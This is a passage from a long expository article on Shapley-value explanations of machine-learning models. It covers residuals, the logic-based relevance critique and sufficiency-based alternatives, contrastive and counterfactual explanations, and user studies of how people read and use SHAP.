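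When the variables are dependent, the meaning of the residual depends on the value function. For interventional values, a group's residual is zero whenever the model is a function of that group plus a function of the rest. For conditional values, the group must also be independent of the rest. For example, suppose the model is x1 + 3x2 at the point (1, 1), and both variables are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional shares are 1 + ρ and 3 − ρ, and both residuals have length 2ρ, although the model contains no interaction.

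The main experiment used 20,560 records from an office room. A small decision tree predicted from the light level and the hour whether anyone was in the room, and it did so very accurately. The researchers explained 1,000 of its predictions, including one for a light level of 320 at hour 10:

| Known | Average predicted chance that someone is there |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 |
| Light | 0.40 |
| Hour | 0.25 |
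| Both | 0.01 |

Learning the light level first raises the prediction by 0.16, but learning it after the hour lowers the prediction by 0.24. Light's share is the average, −0.04, so light looks unimportant. Its residual has a length of 0.2, five times the size of the share. A cluster of predictions had shares near zero and large residuals for light.

This shows that the cancellation occurs in a model trained on real data, but it doesn't show that residuals help people. *Shapley Residuals* acknowledges that users may find residuals as hard to interpret as Shapley values, and doesn't test whether they do. The exact calculation covers every coalition, which limits it to about 20 to 30 variables. A residual also shows only that a variable's effect depends on the other variables, not the direction of that effect in any particular case.

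Interaction indices, which give separate shares to groups of variables, provide some of the missing detail. For a − 2ab at (1, 1), the Shapley-Taylor index gives 1 to a, 0 to b and −2 to the pair, so the cancellation is visible. However, the explanation is longer. Ten variables have 45 pairs, and interactions among three or more variables need further terms.

### Values that guarantee the prediction

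Researchers who explain models with formal logic make a harsher critique. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) ask which of an input's values are enough to guarantee the prediction. A set of values is *sufficient* if fixing them keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other variables take. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any value makes it insufficient. A variable is *relevant* to a prediction if its value belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

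One of their Boolean functions is "(x1 and x2) or (not x1 and x3)". We can read it as a lender's rule for approving existing customers with a good repayment record and new customers with a high income. Suppose the lender rejects an existing customer with a poor record and a high income. Being an existing customer with a poor record is enough to guarantee the rejection. No other minimal set of facts about her guarantees it, so her income is irrelevant.

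Huang and Marques-Silva treat all combinations of inputs as equally likely, so half of all applicants get approved and the variables are independent. If we learn first that her income is high, the chance of approval rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If we already know that her record is poor, it rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Once we know that she is an existing customer, her income makes no difference. Its share is therefore

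1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/8.

Her customer status gets −1/4 and her record gets −3/8.

A relevant variable can also get a Shapley value of zero. For example, a lender approves an existing customer with a good record and a high income. Her customer status and record together guarantee approval, and so do her record and income. Both sets are minimal, so all three variables are relevant. But learning her status raises the chance of approval by 1/4 if we know only her record, lowers it by 1/4 if we know only her income, and otherwise changes nothing. These effects cancel, so her status gets zero, as in the example with a − 2ab.

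A variable that the model uses can be irrelevant to one prediction and decisive for another, whereas an unused variable is irrelevant to every prediction. The lender's rule uses income, because changing income can change the decision for a new customer. The 1/8 for income therefore doesn't violate the model dummy axiom, and it doesn't come from a proxy or an impossible input.

An irrelevant variable can have the largest share. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example that works like an alarm. The alarm sounds if it is switched on and exactly one of three sensors detects something. When it is on and no sensor detects anything, it stays silent. The three sensor readings guarantee the silence whether the switch is on or off, so the switch is irrelevant. But the switch gets a share of 0.172, while each sensor gets −0.120.

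The signs make this less strange, because the switch's positive share means that being on made the alarm more likely to sound. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defense because changing the switch would not have made the alarm sound. They are right about that, and people often rank variables by the size of their shares, which would put the switch first.

### How often the two disagree

There are 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all of them except the two constant ones, at all 16 inputs:

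| What happens for at least one input | Proportion of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant variable gets a nonzero share | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant variable has a larger share than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant variable gets zero | 11.90% |
| A relevant variable gets zero and an irrelevant one doesn't | 3.96% |
| An irrelevant variable has the largest share of all | 1.90% |

(The comparisons ignore the signs of the shares.)

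Each function has 16 chances to produce a mismatch, so these percentages are higher than the risk for a single prediction. An irrelevant variable outranks a relevant one in about 10% of the roughly one million cases, and ranks first in 0.16% of them. Most of these functions are also arbitrary tables of zeros and ones that nobody would train a model to produce.

Trained models are better evidence. Huang and Marques-Silva built decision trees from six public datasets and found that an irrelevant variable outranked a relevant one for between 3% and 59% of the inputs, depending on the dataset. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) examines two trees from earlier publications, one for a medical diagnosis and one for judging whether fruit is ripe, and reports the same mismatch for 19.7% and 16.8% of the inputs. These figures count every possible combination of input values equally, including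 combinations of symptoms that doctors may rarely see, so they don't give the proportion of real patients affected.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the mismatches can occur with arbitrarily many variables. For example, if we add more sensors to the alarm, the switch will still have the largest share. The proofs establish that such functions exist but reveal little about how common they are. For four variables, nearly all of the 65,536 functions give an irrelevant variable a nonzero share, but the lower bound is only about 250.

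The assumption that all inputs are equally likely affects the size of the disagreement. Relevance depends only on which inputs are possible, but Shapley values also depend on how common they are. If a proportion p of the lender's applicants are existing customers, and the other variables stay as before, the rejected customer's income gets a share of (1 − p)/4. Her income is irrelevant whatever the proportion, but its share is 1/8 when p is 0.5 and 0.0025 when p is 0.99.

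### Is relevance the right test?

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* lists several objections to the critique. The best seems to be that Shapley values may measure something other than relevance, so a failure to match it may not be a problem in itself. Relevance concerns what guarantees a prediction, while Shapley values average how much each variable changes the expected output. The rejected customer's high income made no difference to the decision, but it would have raised our estimate of her chances if we hadn't known that she was an existing customer.

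Shapley's theorem implies nothing about minimal sufficient sets, so the critics' counterexamples don't refute it, although the critics argue that no sound theory can survive even one. They have a stronger case against the way people describe the method. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote in 2010 that a variable with no influence on the prediction gets zero. This is true only of a variable that never changes the *expected* output, whichever other variables we know, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the rejected customer's income should get zero.

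Relevance is also flawed as a measure of importance, because it doesn't come in degrees. A variable that matters in one combination out of a million can be as relevant as one that matters in half of them. In the medical tree, one input was relevant to a prediction only as part of a minimal set of four variables, and its Shapley value was zero. That zero could mislead someone who wants every possible reason for the diagnosis, but it seems a reasonable summary if they want only the main ones.

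The dispute has continued. The NeurIPS conference rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, and the reviews are public. A revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game* appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) answers the suspicion that the problem affects only yes-or-no functions by extending the critique to models in which a small change in the inputs can't cause a large jump in the output.

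*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a clear example with numerical outputs. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal chance. If x1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever x2 is. If x1 is 0, the output is −1/2 when x2 is 0 and 3/2 when x2 is 1. At (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output, yet its share is 0 and x2 gets the whole difference of 1/4 from the average. The share of x1 is 0 because learning x1 first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, but learning it after x2 lowers it from 5/4 to 1. The residual of x1 has a length of 1/4, so a user who checked it would have seen that the share of 0 was misleading.

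### A game based on sufficiency

The critics also propose a replacement that keeps Shapley's formula and changes the value function:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the variables in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

For the rejected customer, her status and her record get 1/2 each and her income gets 0. For the approved customer, the record gets 2/3 and the other two variables get 1/6 each. A variable gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also considers the Banzhaf index, which gives every coalition the same weight. Under this index, the approved customer's record gets 3/4 and the other two variables get 1/4 each, so the scores no longer add up to 1.

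The "corrected" SHAP scores of Létoffé and colleagues measure something different from ordinary SHAP scores. They always add up to 1 under Shapley's formula, so they don't divide the difference between the prediction and the average, and they can't show whether a variable raised or lowered the output.

For numerical outputs, the user must also decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. Take f = 100a + b at (1, 1), where each variable can be +1 or −1. Flipping b changes the output from 101 to 99. If any change counts, only a and b together guarantee the output, and each gets 1/2. If the user ignores changes of up to 2, a alone guarantees it, and the scores become 1 and 0. The ordinary Shapley values are 100 and 1, which most people would find more informative.

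Checking whether a set of values guarantees the prediction can take far too long for a complex model. The critics' software, nuSHAP, can instead check this on a sample of inputs, such as the training data. This brings back the problem of sparse data. If no other row contains the applicant's exact income, the sample has no counterexample, so her income alone counts as guaranteeing the prediction.

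Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with those of the shap package on ten tabular datasets and one image dataset. For a fair comparison, they gave nuSHAP the same sampled inputs that shap had used. They scored the agreement between the top-ranked variables from 0 to 1. The average score on the tabular datasets ranged from 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers to 0.05 for one of the larger tables, and it was zero on the images.

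They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two methods. This doesn't fit the scores of 0.84, 0.70 and 0.53 on three of the smaller tables, although rankings of only a few variables overlap considerably by chance. The low scores elsewhere show that the choice of value function matters a lot in practice, but they don't show which ranking is better.

Létoffé and colleagues also want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. This is good advice for a study that used a single patient's Shapley values to claim that a measurement decided her diagnosis. The need is less clear for a study that ranked variables by their average effect over thousands of patients, because a mismatch in some individual predictions doesn't show that the ranking is wrong.

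## Presenting Shapley values to people

Suppose the bank that scored an applicant 60 points below average chose its value function carefully, and no large effects cancelled out in the averaging. The applicant may still not learn what she wants to know from the Shapley values for debt, income and age.

This is the second half of the case that Kumar and colleagues make against Shapley values. They start from three reasons for explaining automated decisions, which Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas set out in 2018:

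- Dignity: people deserve an account of decisions about them, even if they can't do anything with it.
- Action: an explanation can teach people how to get a different result.
- Judgment: an explanation lets people debate whether a model's rules are justifiable.

Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values don't naturally suit any of these purposes, but add that many of their objections also apply to other explanation methods.

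### Why this outcome and not another

If people deserve an explanation for its own sake, we can't judge it by how well it helps them perform a task. Kumar and colleagues turn instead to research on how people explain things to each other. Tim Miller reviewed this research in 2019 and concluded that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened wants to know why it happened rather than Q, an idea Miller credits to the philosopher Peter Lipton. The applicant probably wants to know why she scored 640 rather than a score high enough to get the loan.

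Shapley values instead explain why she got this score rather than the average one. Sometimes the average isn't a possible outcome. The earlier model 2a + 4b + 4ab, for example, has an average output of 0 but never outputs 0. People tend to ask for an explanation when an outcome differs from what they expected, and nobody who understood this model would have expected a 0.

This is a small problem for a credit score, since many applicants score close to 700. The bigger problem is that the applicant has no particular interest in the average.

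Kumar and colleagues also object to averaging over coalitions. Each marginal contribution is a contrast, and the Shapley value averages all of them, whereas people pick out the few contrasts that seem relevant.

They illustrate this with Lipton's beetles. A species has two mutations, M1 and M2, and either one makes a beetle's wings grow long if the beetle lives at a certain temperature. Lipton argues that when people explain why one beetle has long wings and another doesn't, they prefer to cite the temperature, because long wings require it but don't require either mutation in particular. People prefer this explanation even if they know that M1 made this beetle's wings grow.

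Kumar and colleagues don't calculate Shapley values for the beetles, but they are easy to calculate. Let the outcome be 1 for long wings and 0 for normal ones, and let the baseline be a beetle that has neither mutation and lives at another temperature. For a long-winged beetle with only M1, M1 and the temperature get 1/2 each. For one with both mutations, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6.

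So Shapley values divide the credit where Lipton would name one cause. But giving M1 half the credit doesn't seem wrong when the beetle has only M1, because without it the wings would have been normal. The best answer also depends on the other beetle. If the other beetle also has M1 but lives at a different temperature, the temperature gets all the credit. If it lives at the same temperature and has neither mutation, M1 gets all the credit.

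### Choosing what to compare with

One reply is to choose reference cases that fit the question, as Merrick and Taly advise. They demonstrate this with a model that predicts whether LendingClub borrowers will default. The model gave a high-income applicant a score of 0.28, too high for a loan if the lender accepted only the 15% of applicants with the lowest scores. The average score was 0.14 among all applicants and 0.05 among the accepted ones.

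| Variable | Share compared with all applicants | Share compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt relative to income | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The applicant would conclude from the usual comparison that his debts and credit score did not contribute to the rejection, but the comparison with accepted applicants shows that they contributed a little.

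The explanation averages over the reference cases, so it can hide a variable's effect even when those cases are suitable. Merrick and Taly explain a forecast of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour. The hour of the day got a share of only 3. But when they compared the forecast with one reference case at a time, the hour had the largest share in over 60% of the comparisons. The hour raised the forecast relative to some cases and lowered it relative to others, so its shares nearly cancelled in the average.

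Their remedy is to group the reference cases that give similar explanations and report each group separately. For the person discussed earlier, whose predicted income was surprisingly low, they found five groups. One contained 55% of the reference cases, which resembled this person so closely that every share was near zero. Another contained only 4% of the cases, and there capital gains had a share of −0.70, an effect barely visible in the average over all the cases. A few separate contrasts like these are closer to what Miller describes than a single average.

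This answers much of the objection, but it gives a lot of power to whoever picks the comparison group. They can remove age from the explanation by choosing people of the same age as the person whose result is being explained.

### What to change

People often want an explanation so that they can do better next time. Kumar and colleagues give a very simple example in which Shapley values would mislead them. A model has one input, x, which follows a standard normal distribution, and its output is

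f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)².

The average of (x − 1)² is 2, because the variance of x is 1 and the squared distance from its mean to 1 is also 1. The average output is therefore 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, and since x is the only variable, it gets the whole difference of +2.

This person has an above-average x and a large positive share, so she might try to raise x further. But 2 is the highest possible score. If she raised x to 2, her score would fall to 1.

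A reader can't even tell from the share whether raising or lowering x would help. People with x = 0.5 and x = 1.5 both score 1.75, and x gets a share of 1.75 in both cases, but one of them should raise x and the other should lower it. In a linear model with independent variables, a reader could divide the share by the variable's distance from its average to recover the coefficient, but that doesn't work here.

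Kumar and colleagues say that it would not help to compare the person with someone who got the result she wants, because the effect of changing one input is only one of the marginal contributions averaged in a Shapley value. Take the model 2a + 4b + 4ab. Someone at (−1, −1) scores −2 and would like the 10 that people at (1, 1) get. With (1, 1) as the reference, the Shapley values are −4 for a and −8 for b, so she might expect to gain 4 points by changing a and 8 by changing b. In fact, changing only a to 1 lowers her score to −6, and changing only b to 1 leaves it at −2.

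| What she changes | New score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 |
| a only | −6 |
| b only | −2 |
| Both | 10 |

Changing a alone makes things worse, and changing b alone does nothing.

Other methods look for useful changes directly. A counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues formalized in 2017, describes a similar case that gets the desired outcome. Here it would show that she needs to change both inputs. For the person at x = 1 who wants more than 2, the search would correctly find nothing. In 2019, Ustun and colleagues developed a related approach, actionable recourse, which is limited to characteristics that people can change. The advice from either method may fail if changing one entry on the form also changes others, or if the lender has replaced the model by the time she reapplies.

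A Shapley explanation may still help someone challenge a decision. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed SHAP plots against the requirements of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Some found the plots uninformative or too difficult, and two thought they might mislead people. But the experts also saw some use for customers who want to contest a decision, because they would at least "know where to further inquire".

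Doctors interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of cardiovascular care, also saw a place for both SHAP and counterfactual explanations. Most thought SHAP was excellent for a quick overview and often sufficient. Eight wanted to combine several types of explanation, with counterfactuals available when a prediction seemed doubtful. One suggested showing SHAP by default and letting doctors click through to the counterfactuals.

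### How data scientists read the plots

People mostly use Shapley explanations to decide whether a model is acceptable. Kumar and colleagues argue that many of them don't know what the numbers mean and explain them with stories that confirm what they already believe. They cite a 2018 study in which Passi and Jackson followed a company's data science team. At one meeting, managers declared a model useful because the most important variables matched their business intuitions. When other variables looked odd, a data scientist explained that models use "a lot of complex math" to find things people may not understand. No ranking could have counted against the model if expected results were taken as support and odd ones were explained this way.

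In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested data scientists more directly. They gave 11 people at a large technology company a model that predicted incomes from census data, along with a tool for explaining it. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model, or GAM, which adds up one curve per variable, so people can plot the curves to see how it works.

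The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made predicted incomes jump at that age. Only four of the 11 people noticed. Three noticed that two columns contained the same information about education, the kind of duplication that distorts conditional Shapley values. On average, people found about 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user wrote "All's good!" after running a test on age and seeing that it agreed with the plot.

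Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the real plots. The rest saw plots with the variable names rearranged, so that the least important variables appeared most important. This second group had less confidence in the model, but they found the explanations just as reasonable and were just as willing to put the model into use. Across all the groups, about two-thirds gave the model a high rating for readiness. One person who saw the real SHAP plots approved of higher predicted incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit.

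When asked what the scores in the plots for single predictions represented, 5.6% of participants gave an accurate answer and 16.4% a partly accurate one. More than half didn't understand them at all. Many thought the scores were the predictions themselves.

These percentages combine both tools, so the confusion isn't specific to Shapley values. SHAP users read their plots less accurately than GAM users and found the task more demanding, but the two tools explained different models, and several of the researchers had helped build the GAM tool. The survey is better evidence that data scientists approve models too easily than that Shapley values are to blame. People with more experience of machine learning were less willing to put the model into use.

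### Checking a model's alerts

Perhaps people can benefit from the numbers without understanding the theory. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP helps people decide if an alert is correct, as a fraud investigator has to do. In their first experiment, 102 students judged whether a model had correctly predicted that a person earned over $50,000. They judged ten cases without SHAP values, then the same ten with them.

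The students were right 59% of the time without the SHAP values and 61% of the time with them. A statistical test showed that any difference was probably smaller than five percentage points, which is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect. In a separate set of cases, SHAP didn't make the task feel any easier or harder.

The second experiment had 57 participants, mostly graduate students, and used a 13-variable model that predicted whether pupils would pass mathematics. Again there was no significant difference in accuracy, but the estimate was much less precise. The 95% interval ran from roughly halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6, so a large benefit or a large harm is still possible.

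Seeing SHAP values did change the reasons people gave for their decisions. For one pupil, the number of absences had a SHAP value of 0.08, which was large for these data. When explaining their decision about this pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw the SHAP values mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not see them. Weerts and colleagues found changes of this kind in five of 14 cases.

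This attention didn't make people more accurate, which isn't surprising, because Shapley values describe how the model reached its prediction and contain no new information about whether the pupil passed. They can expose a mistake only if the participant knows something the model doesn't capture, such as that a particular pattern makes no sense. Some students reasoned this way in the first experiment. One group thought that a prediction was too low because the model had lowered it for a capital gain.

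Kumar and colleagues cite this study to argue more broadly that Shapley values don't directly answer the specific questions data scientists usually have, such as whether an error has corrupted a variable, whether the model relies on an accidental pattern in the training data, or whether it is biased. A Shapley value may still suggest where to look.

### Eight versions compared on real decisions

None of these studies could show whether the choice of value function makes a difference to users. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values with each other and with no explanation. Its 37 participants made 3,735 reviews of cases from one private set of card payments and four public datasets on credit, income and maternal health. Five participants were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others already knew about machine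 learning and Shapley values.

For each case, participants saw the model's score and the applicant's or customer's details. Except in control cases, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short automatic comments such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The order was random, and participants didn't know which version they were seeing.

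The results are odds ratios. For correct decisions and confidence, a value of 1 means no difference from having no explanation; for clarity, it means no difference from the average explanation. The brackets contain approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| What replaces the absent variables | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background rows (interventional) | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 (0.94–1.49) |
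| Background values, each drawn separately | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
| Values likely given the known ones (conditional) | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 (0.98–1.54) |
| Zeros | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 (0.46–0.70) |
| Averages | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 (0.93–1.48) |
| Any value in the range, equally likely | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) |
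| Values from altered cases with another outcome | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 (0.97–1.61) |
| Rows with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 (0.54–0.86) |

No version reliably made decisions more accurate. All eight confidence ratios are above 1, though four of their intervals include 1. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may therefore encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

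The warning is sensible, but the accuracy results are less conclusive than the researchers suggest when they write that the choice of version has "no meaningful impact". If people made the right decision 80% of the time without an explanation, the interval for conditional values would run from 73% to 85%, and the interval for interventional values from 68% to 81%. Such differences would matter a great deal to a bank. The study also shows only a risk of automation bias, because it measured people's confidence and not whether they followed the model when it was wrong.

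Conditional values raised confidence more than interventional ones did, but the intervals overlap and the study didn't test the two against each other. Participants gave the highest clarity ratings to the version that draws each absent variable separately, and the researchers suggest that people may find explanations easier to follow when they are "true to the model". But ordinary interventional values are true to the model in the same sense, and participants rated them about as clear as conditional ones.

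The conditional values may also have been inaccurate. To produce explanations quickly, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate each version. In their checks, the network's most important variable matched the one from a slower calculation 80% of the time for interventional values, but only 63% for conditional values. They conclude that estimation error doesn't explain the differences between versions, which seems too optimistic given how often the network for conditional values ranked the wrong variable first.

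The last row of the table is evidence against the advice to choose reference cases by their outcome. Participants found that version more confusing than average, even though it is close to what Merrick and Taly recommend. The test may not have been fair, though, because people who don't know which version they are seeing don't know what the comparison is, and a contrastive explanation is hard to follow if nobody states the contrast.

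Researchers often judge explanations by automatic measures instead of asking people. One such measure removes the variables in order of importance and records how quickly the model becomes uncertain, while another adds them back. The version that uses zeros did best on the first measure, and the version that uses rows with chosen predictions did best on the second. Participants were least likely to call these two versions clear. None of the standard measures was associated with higher clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few variables were associated with lower confidence, although many researchers assume that short explanations are easier to use.

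Five of the seven researchers work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, and the card payment data is private. The results don't obviously make such a company look good, and the researchers have published the records of the reviews. But the company's needs did shape the study, which left out causal Shapley values and generative methods for estimating conditional ones because they are too slow for systems that must respond within milliseconds. The study was also too short to show whether people learn to use explanations better with practice.

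An earlier experiment had even less favorable results. According to *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), Jesus and others found in 2021 that people were less accurate with SHAP or LIME, another attribution method, than with the raw data alone.

### Evidence of benefits

Explanations do help with some tasks. Weerts and colleagues mention a 2014 experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which Shapley explanations made people significantly better at predicting what a model would do. Predicting a model's output is an easier test for an explanation than spotting the model's mistakes, because people need to know about the model and not about the world.

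*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two experiments in which people made decisions with help from a model. When the task was to spot deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. This is evidence that explanations can help people make decisions, although the analysis isn't specific to Shapley values.

For images, the choice of players seems to matter. A single pixel means little to a person, so *MorphoSHAP* (2026) assigns credit to simple geometric shapes. In a test with 43 people and 150 images, participants used the highlighted parts to guess what the model had detected. They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 81.6% with PartitionSHAP, an older method that divides the image into a hierarchy of regions. Grad-CAM, which doesn't use Shapley values, scored slightly higher at 91.7%, but participants answered fastest with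 MorphoSHAP. A high score in this test may mean only that the highlighted parts were easy to recognize.

Medical studies often report that people like explanations or act on them, but this doesn't show that they make better decisions. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for patients before surgery, and then saw a computer's advice. They accepted the advice more often when it came with a clinical explanation than with SHAP values alone or no explanation. Whether this improved their decisions depends on how good the advice was.

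The nurses in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* could look up SHAP explanations of their shifts, and 82 of 156 did so regularly. Those who used the explanations more tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of 0.456), but the researchers point out that satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. They didn't test whether the nurses understood the explanations.

Presentation makes a large difference to such ratings. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes software that uses a language model to explain SHAP plots in words. Non-experts rated the plots' clarity at an average of 1.55 without an explanation, 2.64 with a generic one, and 3.28 with one written for the context. Medical experts could already read the plots and preferred a short explanation. In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, 206 clinicians compared three displays of SHAP values covering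 several hours of a patient's stay and favored a heatmap.

Ratings of this kind may be a poor measure of understanding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured ratings and understanding separately, using an artificial task with a known correct explanation. They showed 200 people graphs of a quantity over time, with highlighting like that of an attribution method, and asked them to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. Each person had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 test rounds without. For some people, the highlighting covered exactly the part of the graph that determined the AI's choice. For others, it overlapped with that part by 85%, 70% or 55%.

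People predicted less accurately when the highlighting was 70% correct than when it was fully correct, but they did no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. If this carries over to Shapley values, small errors in estimating them may not matter much to users, but large ones probably do. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance.

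Participants' own ratings matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. In real use, people can't check whether an explanation is correct, so they can't tell when to trust their sense that they understand it. Some participants predicted the AI's choices well but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI had used.
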